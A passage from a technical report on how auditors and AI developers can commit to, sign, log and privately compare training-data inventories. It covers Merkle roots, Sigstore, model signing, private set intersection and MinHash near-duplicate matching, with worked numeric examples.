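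The date is harder to establish. The G7 guidance includes a timestamp for the latest change to the inventory, but if the developer's own computer supplies the time, the developer can backdate it. A trustworthy date needs evidence outside the developer's control. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on tampering with audio training data, suggests publishing the root to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Its examples include Certificate Transparency, a blockchain and the version-control system git. A dishonest developer can rewrite the history of its own git repository, so git is a weak choice unless other people hold copies.

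Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, runs a public log of this kind called Rekor. As Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, a developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and creates a new key pair. Sigstore issues a certificate tying the public key to that identity, typically valid for about ten minutes. The developer then signs the hash and sends the signature to Rekor, which adds it to its own Merkle tree and returns an inclusion proof. The developer no longer needs the private key after this, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

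A log entry shows that the root existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. A developer could log ten different inventories on the same day and, after an incident, open whichever one looked best. To prevent this, the parties could agree in advance which identity will sign and that each model gets one entry, and the auditor could watch the log for additional entries.

Logs can also cover the course of training. Xu and colleagues record the documents used at each step, along with a commitment to the weights, and chain the records by hashing each one together with the previous hash, h(t) = SHA-256(h(t−1), entry(t)). Changing one entry therefore changes every hash after it. But a developer that holds the whole ledger can recompute the later hashes, so the chain protects against rewriting only if someone else has already recorded the final hash. Xu and colleagues suggest putting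 that hash on a blockchain, but leave this to future work.

### Signing and inventories in practice

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program for signing model files, released in April 2025 through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A common format followed in June, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signer makes a manifest, a list of files with the hash of each, and signs the whole list once. The manifest can cover weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets together.

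CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, explains why signing a single manifest, which lists the hash of each file, is better than signing every file separately. With separate signatures, the files can get out of sync, and the user has more to download and check. With a manifest, the user verifies one signature, recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the list. Someone who needs only some of the files can check those alone.

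Signing a large model takes little longer than reading its files. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 2,276 gigabytes of files for Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest open models, in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The signature added 0.6 seconds. At that speed, hashing ten terabytes of training text would take a little over two hours.

Adoption of signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Studies from 2023 and 2024, cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, used an older signing option. Those studies predate the newer tools. In software generally, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded code changes, but only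 0.02% of the signed changes used certificate-based signatures, the family that includes Sigstore's. None of these figures measures how many training datasets have been signed.

Official guidance is moving towards hashes and signatures. In July, the US cyber agency CISA and partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which updates the general list for software. According to the Australian partner, ASD's ACSC (2026), the new fields include an author signature, a hash for each component and the hash algorithm used. The G7's AI fields add to this general list.

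Public documentation of AI models rarely has enough detail to fill these fields. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every inventory had the basic required structure, but the fields drawn from model cards, the descriptions in which publishers can name their datasets, were often sparse or empty. Because the researchers generated the inventories themselves, the results reflect what publishers disclose, not how many keep inventories. An auditor working from public information would often have no dataset entries to compare.

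### What a signature proves

A valid signature on an inventory shows that someone with the private key signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the inventory was true. CoSAI makes this explicit by ending every signed claim with the phrase "as attested by identity A". Whether the claim concerns the hash of a file, the data and process that produced a model, or a test score, the reader decides whether to trust A, and can stop trusting A if a claim proves false. This may be enough for a company choosing which models to download, but an auditor's job is to test A's claims.

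Meiklejohn and colleagues likewise note that a dataset commitment does not prove that the developer trained on the committed list. *Poisoned Acoustics* partly addresses this by having the training program recompute the Merkle root before it loads any data, and stop if the root doesn't match the committed one. This protects the developer from an intruder who alters the dataset, but a dishonest developer can remove the check.

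CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before its release, and a signature made at publication would then be valid for the altered file. The signer may also know little about how the model was made. For example, NVIDIA signed the copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in its catalogue. The signature identifies the file NVIDIA published but is not evidence about the data Meta used.

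A signature is still useful against a dishonest developer. If the auditor later finds that the developer trained on d7, a signed and logged inventory without d7 shows what the developer claimed and when. The developer could not say that someone else edited the list unless it could plausibly claim that a thief had used its key.

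## Comparing two lists without revealing them

Salted commitments fix each party's record but don't let the parties compare them without opening them. Suppose each party has a single item, such as the Merkle root of a dataset. If they exchange plain hashes, whoever goes second can copy the other's hash and claim a match. They could prevent this by both publishing salted commitments before opening them, but each would then see the other's hash. If the item is guessable, such as a public dataset or a short document, the other party could identify it by hashing guesses, so the parties need a protocol that tells them whether the hashes match without showing either one.

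### Testing a single item

A private equality test reveals only whether two items are the same. One version borrows from Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. A public rule turns each item into a number, and each party picks a secret exponent. Both numbers are raised to both exponents, and the parties compare the results. Since (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ, equal items give equal results regardless of which exponent is applied first.

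In the earlier example, the developer has d5 and the auditor has d5′, which differs by one word. Suppose the rule gives 8 for d5 and 12 for d5′. Suppose also that the developer's secret power is 3 and the auditor's is 5. They work modulo 23, which means they divide each result by 23 and keep the remainder.

1. The auditor computes 12⁵ = 18 and sends 18.
2. The developer computes 18³ = 13 and, for its own document, 8³ = 6. It sends both numbers.
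3. The auditor computes 6⁵ = 2 and compares it with 13. The numbers differ, so the documents differ.

If the developer had also held d5′, it would have sent 12³ = 3 instead of 6. The auditor would then have computed 3⁵ = 13, a match.

With such a small modulus, the auditor could find the developer's power by trying all ten possibilities. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, where nobody knows a practical way to recover the power. They also rely on a slightly stronger assumption, called decision Diffie-Hellman, that someone given x, xᵃ and another element y cannot tell yᵃ from a random element.

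The public rule in the example gives only squares modulo 23 (2 is a square because 5² = 25, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23). If it gave both squares and non-squares, each message would leak one bit about the item, because raising a number to an odd power doesn't change whether it is a square. Hashing an item to a number h and using gʰ for some fixed g would also be unsafe, because an auditor that knew one of the developer's documents could work back to gᵃ and use it to test guesses about all the others.

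### Matching whole lists

Private set intersection (PSI) extends the test to whole lists. The table below shows the same two powers applied to the six documents on each side of the example.

| Document | Number x | Developer's x³ | Auditor's x⁵ | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| d2 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| d3 | 4 | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| d4 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| d5 | 8 | 6 | – | 2 |
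| d6 | 9 | 16 | – | 6 |
| d5′ | 12 | – | 18 | 13 |
| d7 | 13 | – | 4 | 18 |

The auditor starts by sending its masked list: 9, 13, 12, 2, 18, 4. The developer learns that the list has six entries, but cannot tell what they are. It cubes each number and returns the results in the same order: 16, 12, 3, 8, 13, 18. It also cubes its own six numbers, shuffles them and sends them as 6, 18, 8, 16, 9, 4. It shuffles them because the order of a list can reveal something about its contents, for example if the list is alphabetical.

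The auditor raises the developer's six numbers to the fifth power and gets 2, 3, 16, 6, 8 and 12. Four of these (16, 12, 3 and 8) are the first four numbers in the list the developer returned. The auditor put d1 to d4 in those places, so it knows both sides have these four documents. The unmatched 2 and 6 stand for d5 and d6, but the auditor can't work that out without the developer's power. The protocol treats d5 and d5′ as unrelated, and matching them would require a fuzzy version of PSI.

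*Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to work that predates the term "private set intersection". The method was slow at first because both parties have to compute a large power for every item. Modern versions handle lists of about a million (2²⁰) items in tens of seconds.

### Faster protocols

The auditor in the example could also have undone the power it applied. Raising 16 to the ninth power modulo 23 cancels the auditor's earlier fifth power and gives 8, the developer's masked value for d1. The auditor would then have the output of the developer's secret function for d1, without the developer knowing which document it was.

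One protocol with this effect is an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF). A pseudorandom function F(k, x) takes a key k and an input x, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. In the oblivious version, one party supplies the key and learns nothing, while the other supplies x and learns only F(k, x) (Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar, *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models*, 2024). *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI*, by Han, Kim and colleagues, describes how to build PSI from an OPRF. The auditor obtains F for every item on its list. The developer, which holds the key, computes F for its own items and sends the results in random order, and the auditor looks for values that appear in both sets of results.

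The fastest protocols replace most of the large powers with ordinary hashing. Ling and colleagues' design starts with a few oblivious transfers. In each one, the auditor has two random keys, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the developer receives one key, cᵢ, which is aᵢ if a secret bit sᵢ is 0 and bᵢ if it is 1. The auditor doesn't learn which key the developer received, and the developer doesn't learn the other key. Comparing two lists of about a million items takes 80 of these transfers in the semi-honest version and 128 in the malicious one.

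For each document y on its list, the auditor hashes y with the keys aᵢ and bᵢ to get one bit from each, then computes Dᵢ(y) = H(aᵢ, y) ⊕ H(bᵢ, y), where ⊕ gives 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The auditor sends all these values in an oblivious key-value store, a data structure that returns the right D(y) for each document on the auditor's list without revealing which documents those are.

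The developer looks up each of its own documents x in the store. For each i, it computes H(cᵢ, x) if sᵢ is 0, and H(cᵢ, x) ⊕ Dᵢ(x) if sᵢ is 1. If x is on both lists, the result is H(aᵢ, x) in either case, because when sᵢ is 1 the two copies of H(bᵢ, x) cancel. The developer hashes the resulting string of bits and sends the hash. The auditor knows every aᵢ, so it can compute the same hash for each document on its own list. If only the developer has a document, the auditor cannot reproduce its hash.

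Most other fast protocols follow *VOLE-PSI*, by Rindal and Schoppmann, which also uses a key-value store but generates the secret masks with a different tool, vector oblivious linear evaluation. This tool gives the parties long lists of random numbers related by an equation that neither party can check alone. Ling and colleagues report that their protocol runs about 1.5 times faster than protocols of this kind and sends slightly less data.

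### What the result gives away

PSI normally reveals the length of each list as well as the result. A developer can hide its exact number of documents by adding dummy entries up to a round number, but the auditor still learns an upper limit.

The definition of privacy also has to cover documents that are on neither list. Wang, Banawan and Ulukus (2020), in *Private Set Intersection*, give an example in which one party has a, b, c and d, and the other has a, c, e, f, g and h. The first party should learn that they share a and c, but not that the other party has e or that it lacks i, which is on neither list.

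The parties can also agree on a narrower result than the shared documents themselves. In the running example, the auditor would learn the following.

| Agreed output | Result | What else the auditor can work out |
|---|---|---|
| The shared documents | d1, d2, d3, d4 | The developer's list lacks d5′ and d7 |
| The number shared | 4 | The developer's list lacks two of the auditor's documents |
| Whether at least five are shared | No | The lists share between none and four |
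| Whether the lists are identical | No | At least one document differs |

In the Diffie-Hellman version, the developer can reveal only the number of matches by shuffling the auditor's masked values before returning them. The auditor still finds four matches but cannot tell which documents they belong to. De Cristofaro, Gasti and Tsudik (2012) designed protocols for computing this number in *Fast and private computation of cardinality of set intersection and union*. The problem had then received less attention than finding the shared items.

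A threshold protocol reveals details only if the overlap is large enough. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes such a protocol for comparing image hashes on a customer's device with a list on Apple's server. Each image has a random identifier and some attached data. The server learns the identifiers of the matching images even below the threshold, but it can read their attached data only above it. Other protocols hide the matches completely below the threshold, but they did not meet Apple's limits on speed and communication.

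A protocol reveals the least when its only output is a single yes or no. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2022) describes protocols for a client with one set of items and a server with many sets. The protocol applies a matching rule to each of the server's sets, then combines the answers into one result, such as whether any set matched. In an audit, the client's set could be the questions in a hidden test, and the server's sets could be the developer's datasets. The auditor could learn whether any dataset contains at least half the questions without learning which dataset or which questions. To compare scores on leaked and unleaked questions, the auditor would need to know which questions leaked.

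They get this result by computing on encrypted data. The server can build a polynomial that equals zero at each of its items, such as (z − 2)(z − 3)(z − 4) for a set containing 2, 3 and 4. The client encrypts its items and sends them to the server, which evaluates the polynomial at each one without decrypting it. A result of zero means a match, and the server multiplies each result by a random number so that a nonzero result shows only that the item didn't match. The server can then apply the matching rule to the encrypted results, and the client decrypts only the final answer.

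An example from chemistry shows why EdalatNejad and colleagues take these steps. Chemists describe a compound by a fingerprint of n bits, and a buyer may want to know whether a seller's database has anything similar to its own compound. If the seller reveals exact similarity scores, a buyer can reconstruct a secret fingerprint by comparing it with n + 1 known compounds.

### Repeated queries

The same kind of attack works on a list of documents, even if each run reveals only how many documents the two lists share. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of 1,024 articles the developer has, and a first run shows that the lists share exactly one. The auditor then enters half of the articles and sees whether the count is one or zero. Each run like this halves the number of candidates, so ten of them identify the article.

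Real attacks can do better by exploiting patterns in the data. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2022) studied COVID-19 contact tracing, where an app might reveal how many of a user's contacts were infected. In 135 runs, an attack that used people's features identified 25.9 tokens belonging to infected patients, 1.5 times as many as a simpler attack. Document lists may be vulnerable in the same way, since a developer that copied one page of a website probably copied others.

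Thresholds slow these attacks but don't stop them. If the protocol reveals whether at least five documents match, an auditor who knows that d1 to d4 are on the developer's list can enter those four with one new document. The answer is yes exactly when the new document is on the developer's list.

The auditor can't run the protocol without the developer, so the developer can limit the number of runs. This is an advantage over publishing hashes, because anyone can test guesses against published hashes indefinitely. Requiring a minimum length for the auditor's list would add little protection, since the auditor could fill it with meaningless entries. Several auditors could also pool their results, so the developer would have to set one limit on their combined runs.

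Another remedy is to add noise to the count. *Split Count and Share* (2023) presents a differentially private protocol for estimating the size of the overlap. In the usual definition of differential privacy, if two lists differ in one item, the probability of any given output changes by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The protocol needs the same amount of communication however long the lists are, and its estimates are accurate for large lists. But the privacy guarantee weakens with each run, and the total ε for ten runs can be ten times that of a single run. The noise also makes the count useless for checking whether a particular test question leaked.

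In Apple's protocol, the customer's device adds the noise by marking some images as synthetic matches. These always appear to match but never count towards the threshold, so the server can't be sure how many real matches there are until their number passes the threshold.

The parties could also commit to their lists before the first run and prove in every run that they are using those lists. The auditor then can't choose new test items in response to earlier results, and the developer can't drop a document once it suspects what the auditor is looking for. Fixed lists also prevent honest auditors from following up on what they find, unless the parties agree on times when items can be added.

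### Time and traffic

Comparing million-item lists takes about a second on ordinary hardware. Ling and colleagues ran their tests on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The figures below assume a fast local network. In *A Plug-n-Play Framework for Scaling Private Set Intersection to Billion-sized Sets*, Badrinarayanan, Kumaresan and colleagues gave each party a cluster of six servers.

| Protocol | Items on each list | Security | Time | Data sent |
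|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rindal and Schoppmann | 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | Malicious | 6.2 seconds | Under 59 MB |
| Ling and colleagues | 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | Semi-honest | 0.74 seconds | 30 MB |
| Ling and colleagues | 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | Malicious | 0.76 seconds | 36 MB |
| Ling and colleagues | 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | Malicious | 14.6 seconds | 571 MB |
| Badrinarayanan and colleagues | 100 million | Semi-honest | About 8 minutes | About 12 GB |
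| Badrinarayanan and colleagues | 1 billion | Semi-honest | 83 minutes | Not stated |

A slow connection lengthens the comparison more than a slow computer does. At 10 megabits a second, Ling and colleagues' protocol for protecting against cheating participants took about eight minutes to compare the 17-million-item lists.

An earlier comparison of a billion items took 34.2 hours on two servers. Badrinarayanan and colleagues cut this time by running parts of the job in parallel. Each party hashes its items, sorts them into bins by hash and adds dummy items until every bin has the same size. The parties then run PSI separately on each pair of bins. Sorting by hash protects privacy, because if the parties sorted documents by first letter, the size of each bin would reveal how many began with that letter. For 100 million items, the private comparison took at most 77% longer than an unprotected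 comparison between the same two clusters.

Training sets for language models can run to trillions of tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, a set of 15 trillion tokens has 15 billion documents. If time and traffic grew in proportion to length, comparing two lists of that length on the same clusters would take about 21 hours and send roughly 1.8 terabytes. This is a rough extrapolation to lists 15 times longer than any in the table, and the protocol assumes semi-honest parties. Still, a company that can afford to train on that much text could probably handle the running time and data transfer.

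An auditor's list will often be far shorter than the developer's. If the auditor has 1,000 test questions and the developer has 15 billion documents, the Diffie-Hellman version still requires the developer to send a masked value for every document, which comes to 480 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. The developer could send these values once and reuse them for later queries. In EdalatNejad and colleagues' protocols, the traffic depends only on the length of the auditor's list, but the developer still has to compute over its whole collection.

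Abadi and colleagues applied PSI to text for training language models. In their setting, federated learning, many parties train one model without pooling their data, and PSI is used to remove documents that more than one party holds. With 50 parties and 2¹⁹ items each, about 26 million in total, one version took 1,160 seconds and another took 7,653. The slower version required less work from each party (111 seconds instead of 641). Both versions assume semi-honest parties and a helper that does not collude with any of them.

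### What malicious security covers

Security proofs for these protocols compare the real run with an imaginary run where both parties hand their lists to an honest referee who returns only the agreed result. A protocol is secure against malicious parties if a cheating party can achieve no more in the real run than it could with the referee.

The simple Diffie-Hellman version fails this standard. A cheating developer could return 1 for each of the auditor's six numbers and include 1 among its own. Since 1⁵ = 1, the auditor would see six matches, including d7, which the developer doesn't have. The developer could instead return random numbers and, in a group of realistic size, the auditor would find no matches. The auditor could prevent both attacks by rejecting the number 1 and requiring a zero-knowledge proof that the developer used the same power throughout.

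But the referee accepts any list, so a developer can hide a forbidden work by leaving it out, which has the same effect as returning a random number for it. Bhowmick and colleagues did not try to guarantee a correct result against a malicious customer, because the customer can always withhold data. Malicious security therefore doesn't stop a developer from denying that it has a document, though it does make it hard to claim one it lacks. This makes it much more useful for checking that a developer holds required safety data than for finding pirated books.

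The auditor can cheat by testing more documents than it declared. Han and colleagues found a flaw in the security proof behind several leading protocols, including Rindal and Schoppmann's. A malicious auditor can hash many candidate documents in advance, then construct a key-value store that works for more of them than the protocol should allow. The auditor may then learn that the developer lacks some documents the auditor was not supposed to ask about. In Ling and colleagues' version for malicious parties, the developer chooses a random value at the start of the run, which is added to the hashes so that the auditor can't benefit from hashing documents in advance. A limit on the length of the auditor's list may still be somewhat loose in practice.

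Ling and colleagues' protocol for revealing only the number of shared items is, like most protocols of its type, secure only against semi-honest parties. They know of one version of the underlying method that is secure against malicious parties, but it ran nearly 20 times slower than a semi-honest alternative. Developers and auditors who distrust each other may therefore have to choose between revealing less and guarding against more kinds of cheating.

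In most of these protocols, only one party gets the result. If that is the auditor, it could lie to the developer about what it found, or say nothing. The parties can run the protocol a second time with the roles reversed, but either could enter a different list or quit after getting its own answer.

### Authorised lists

Authorised PSI restricts which items a party can enter. An authority signs each item the party is entitled to use, and the party proves during the run that it has a valid signature for every item it enters, without revealing the items or signatures. For example, if a copyright registry signed the hashes of a publisher's books, the publisher could search a developer's list only for those books.

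Signatures could constrain the developer as well. If data suppliers signed every document they delivered, the developer could not pad its list with documents it never received, but it could still omit some that it did. To prevent omissions, a supplier would have to sign a list of everything it delivered, and the developer would have to prove that it had entered every item. This works for a dataset from a single supplier. No outside authority can sign a complete list of what a developer scraped from the web unless it watched the scraping, and even a complete list of what the developer received would not show what it used in training.

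### Zero-knowledge sets

Some auditors do not need to hide what they are looking for. A novelist, for example, reveals no secret by asking whether their published novel is in a training set. In 2003, Micali, Rabin and Kilian introduced zero-knowledge sets, which suit this situation. The developer publishes a short commitment to its list. When someone later names a document, the developer can prove whether it is in the committed set. The proof reveals nothing else, not even the size of the set.

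The construction uses a tree with one level for each bit of a hash, so every possible hash has its own place. With 256-bit hashes, the tree has 2²⁵⁶ places, too many to build, so the developer builds only the branches that lead to its documents, using ordinary commitments. At the top of each empty branch, it puts a special commitment with no fixed content. If someone asks about a document that belongs on an empty branch, the developer fills in a path that ends in "absent". The developer cannot use a special commitment in a proof that a document is present, and it cannot open an ordinary one in two ways, so it cannot give contradictory answers about the same document.

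Meiklejohn and colleagues' tree, with its salted leaves and verifiable random function, serves nearly the same purpose. Both designs have an advantage over plain PSI when many people want to query a developer's list, because a single public commitment means everyone gets answers about the same list. In plain PSI, the developer could enter one list for a regulator and another for a publisher.

### A query system for copyright owners

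*PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023), a short paper for a workshop on generative AI and law, proposes letting copyright owners query a trainer's committed data. The trainer commits to its dataset and weights together. A trusted verifier, such as a government agency, checks proofs about the quality of the data and how the trainer used it, then endorses the commitment. Owners can then ask about particular works, and the trainer answers each query with a Merkle proof that the work is or is not in the dataset. Owners rely on the endorsement, so they don't have to check the proofs about training, which take more computation.

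Sun and Zhang tested the queries on CIFAR-10, a standard collection that includes 50,000 small training images. With SHA-256, the proofs that 1,000 images were absent contained 7,163 hashes in total and took 53 milliseconds to check. The proofs that 1,000 images were present contained 246,158 hashes and took 17 seconds. That is about 246 hashes per image, close to the 256 bits in each hash. The tree therefore probably has one level per bit, and proofs of absence probably stop early, where a branch is empty. An ordinary Merkle tree for 50,000 images would need only 16 hashes to prove that one was present.

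The reported accuracy is 100% for the Merkle proofs, compared with at most 63.7% for a leading membership inference attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the attack needs no cooperation from the trainer, whereas the proofs only describe the list the trainer committed to. The link between that list and the model depends on the verifier's endorsement, which the experiments did not test.

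If the hashes in a proof are unsalted, an owner may be able to test guesses about other items against them. Sun and Zhang say that owners learn nothing beyond the answers to their queries, because nobody can reverse a hash, but they do not mention salts. The trainer also has to learn at least the hash of the work in question to find the right branch.

Like exact PSI, the system recognises only identical files, so if the trainer cropped a picture before training on it, the photographer would receive a valid proof that the original was absent.

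## Edited documents and near-duplicate matching

Every exact method, from a plain hash to private set intersection, treats an altered copy as a new item, so an auditor who holds d5′ learns only that the developer's list lacks d5′. A photographer whose picture was cropped before training has the same problem.

Near-duplicate matching instead counts any pair above an agreed similarity threshold as a match. It can miss a copy that someone has edited too much or match two documents that only look alike, errors that exact hashing practically never makes.

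### How copies come to differ

Most altered copies have innocent causes. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) lists boilerplate, formatting changes, reused templates, minor edits and the spread of one text across several sources. Developers add further differences when they clean their data, for example by stripping menus from web pages, converting character encodings, deleting telephone numbers or cutting long documents into chunks. Any of these steps changes the bytes and breaks an exact match.

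Cleaning also removes whole documents, because developers often keep only one copy from each group of near-duplicates. PUFFER, a system for doing this, keeps the copy that comes first in a fixed order of files and rows. If the developer's raw data contained both d5 and d5′, PUFFER would keep whichever came first, and the auditor might hold the other.

Near-duplicates are common even in cleaned collections. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) classed 3.04% of the 360 million web documents in C4 and 13.63% of the 31 million news articles in RealNews as near-duplicates. The creators of both datasets had already tried to remove repeated text.

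A developer that wanted to hide d5 could also change one word, and the auditor would see the same mismatch. A similarity score doesn't help either, since it measures how much of the text changed, not why. The auditor needs other evidence of the reason, such as the developer's cleaning program. If the auditor runs that program on its own copy and the hashes then agree, the cleaning explains the difference. This works for steps that handle each document separately and always give the same output for the same input. It fails when the developer joins documents before cutting them into chunks.

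### Shingles and the Jaccard index

The usual way to compare two texts is to break each into shingles, which are overlapping runs of consecutive words or characters. In five-word shingles, the phrase "the auditor keeps a second copy" gives "the auditor keeps a second" and "auditor keeps a second copy". If A and B are the sets of shingles in two documents, their Jaccard index is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

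It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

Suppose d5 has 200 words and all its five-word shingles are distinct. It has 196 of them, one starting at each word except the last four. Changing one word in the middle replaces the five shingles that contain it. The two versions still share 191, and each has five of its own, so J = 191/201, or about 0.95. Ten changes, spaced so that no shingle contains two of them, replace 50 shingles, so J falls to 146/246, or about 0.59, even though 95% of the words are unchanged.

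An edit lowers the score of a short text more than that of a long one. A 20-word test question has only 16 five-word shingles, and changing one word near the middle reduces J to 11/21, about 0.52. A threshold that works for articles would miss a test question after a single change. Two-word shingles would raise the score to 17/21, about 0.81, but unrelated texts share many two-word phrases. Adir, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection*, show that longer shingles also lower the score for a misspelt address. "Sunset Blvd, Los Angeles" and "Sunet Blvd, Los Angeles" score 0.68 with five-character shingles and 0.56 with eleven-character ones.

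The index also falls when the documents differ in length. If the developer's file is a 2,000-word page that contains all of d5, the two share all 196 of d5's shingles, but J is only 196/1,996, or about 0.10. To find copied passages, Lee and colleagues also search for identical runs of at least 50 tokens. An auditor and a developer could do this privately by entering a hash of every 50-token run into a PSI protocol, but a 1,000-token document would then need 951 entries instead of one.

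### MinHash and banding

Comparing 1,000 documents with a billion others means comparing a trillion pairs of shingle sets. MinHash makes each comparison faster by reducing each set to a fixed number of values. Each value is the smallest number that a hash function produces from the document's shingles.

Among all the shingles that occur in either of two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents keep the same number if that shingle is in both and different numbers if it is in only one, so the probability that their numbers agree is J. With k different hash functions, the share of positions where the two documents agree estimates J with an error of around 1/√k.

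Banding avoids comparing every pair. Each document's values are divided into b bands of r values, and each band is hashed into a single key. Two documents match if they have the same key for at least one band. All r values in a band agree with probability Jʳ, so the band differs with probability 1 − Jʳ. All b bands differ with probability (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ, which gives

P(match) = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

With 20 bands of ten values, the copy of d5 with one changed word is almost certain to match. Each band matches with probability J¹⁰, which is about 0.60, so the chance that all 20 bands differ is about one in a hundred million. For the copy with ten changed words, J¹⁰ is about 0.005, and the probability that at least one band matches is about 0.10.

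Banding takes little enough storage and computing time to use on the largest collections. PUFFER stores 128 bytes for each document, as 16 keys of eight bytes. It indexed a billion documents in about 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the keys, and Yang and colleagues report using it on more than 30 billion. A developer that removes near-duplicates this way already has most of what it needs for a comparison. The auditor would have to use the same shingles, hash functions and bands, or its keys would not match even for identical documents.

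### Missed and false matches

The parties can catch more edited copies by dividing the same 200 values into 40 bands of five. The table gives the probability of a match under each setting. The last two rows are for different pages that share some boilerplate, such as menus and legal notices.

| Pair | J | 20 bands of ten | 40 bands of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| d5 and a copy with one word changed | 0.95 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |
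| d5 and a copy with ten words changed | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Different pages, much shared boilerplate | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| Different pages, little shared boilerplate | 0.10 | 0.000000002 | 0.0004 |

The looser setting finds most copies with ten changes, but it also produces many false matches when the collections are large. Suppose an auditor compares 1,000 documents with a developer's billion, and one pair in a million shares enough boilerplate for J to be 0.30. The stricter setting would falsely match about 120 of the resulting million pairs, and the looser one about 93,000.

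A second check can remove many of these. After banding, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs with an edit similarity above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Counted in words, the copy of d5 with ten changes scores 0.95, while two pages that share only a menu score far lower. A loose first stage followed by a strict second one therefore suits edited copies. Lee and colleagues' first stage was strict, with 450 bands of 20 values, and by the formula above, the copy with ten changes would have had about a 1.3% chance of passing it.

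Bore, Mishra and colleagues measured how many near-duplicates such systems miss in practice (*FOLD*, 2026). They compared every pair in a set of three million web pages, which took five days, and counted pairs with J of at least 0.7 as near-duplicates. IBM's banding software took two hours and found 92% of these pairs. The other methods tested found between 51% and 82%. An auditor who gets no match from such a system therefore cannot conclude that no similar document exists, even if the developer has been honest.

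Some false matches would remain even with better settings. C4 contains flight advertisements that differ only in the cities, months and number of flights, and any reasonable threshold would treat them as near-duplicates. Lee and colleagues found 280 groups of near-duplicates in C4 with more than 5,000 members each, including one with 250,933. If the auditor's list included one page from that largest group, it could match about 250,000 of the developer's documents. The parties therefore have to decide whether to count matching pairs or only the auditor's documents that have at least one match.

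The right similarity threshold depends on how the matches will be used. An auditor looking for leaked test questions can accept many false matches if someone can review them, because a missed question would spoil the test. A copyright owner who plans to sue needs far fewer false matches. Exact hashes are better for checking that an old inventory hasn't changed, because that check shouldn't tolerate any difference.

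### A fingerprint for a whole dataset

MinHash can also compare whole datasets, using documents or pictures in place of shingles. *Datasig*, a prototype that the security company Trail of Bits released in May 2025, hashes each item in a dataset and then applies MinHash to the set of hashes. The resulting fingerprint has 400 values, regardless of the dataset's size. Two parties compare fingerprints position by position to estimate what share of their combined items they have in common. The expected error is up to about five percentage points, and longer fingerprints would reduce it.

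The company tested the tool on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. When the tool compared the full training set with half of it, it estimated a similarity of 52.5%, against a true figure of 50%. When it compared the test set with the training and test sets combined, it estimated 13%, against a true figure of 14.28%.

In the six-document example, the two lists share four of eight different documents, so their similarity is 0.5. Counting d5 and d5′ as the same document would give 5/7, or about 0.71. Datasig would estimate 0.5, because it hashes each item exactly before it applies MinHash. If a developer slightly resized every picture in a dataset, the estimate would fall to zero.

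The fingerprint is also too coarse to reveal a small omission. If a developer removed one item from a dataset of a million, all 400 values would almost certainly stay the same. A Merkle root would change, but it would not show that the two versions were nearly identical. An inventory could include both, using the root to detect any change and the fingerprint to estimate its size.

Datasig lets the parties compare datasets without exchanging them, but the fingerprint still leaks some information about their contents. Each of its 400 values comes from one item in the dataset. Anyone with a public picture can run it through the same functions, and if it produces one of those values, the picture is almost certainly in the dataset.

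### Computing similarity in private

The parties can avoid this leak by putting their MinHash values through a PSI protocol. In *EsPRESSo* (Blundo, De Cristofaro and Gasti, 2011), each party labels its values with their positions in its list, and the two run a protocol that reveals only how many labelled values the lists share. Dividing that number by k gives the estimate of J. With 400 values each, d5 and d5′ would share about 380.

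The amount of cryptographic work depends only on k, so comparing two datasets of a billion documents takes no more work than comparing two pages. One suggested use is for the organisers of two conferences to check whether an author has sent both the same paper. The security argument covers semi-honest parties. But each run compares only one pair, so checking each of 1,000 documents against each of a billion would take a trillion runs.

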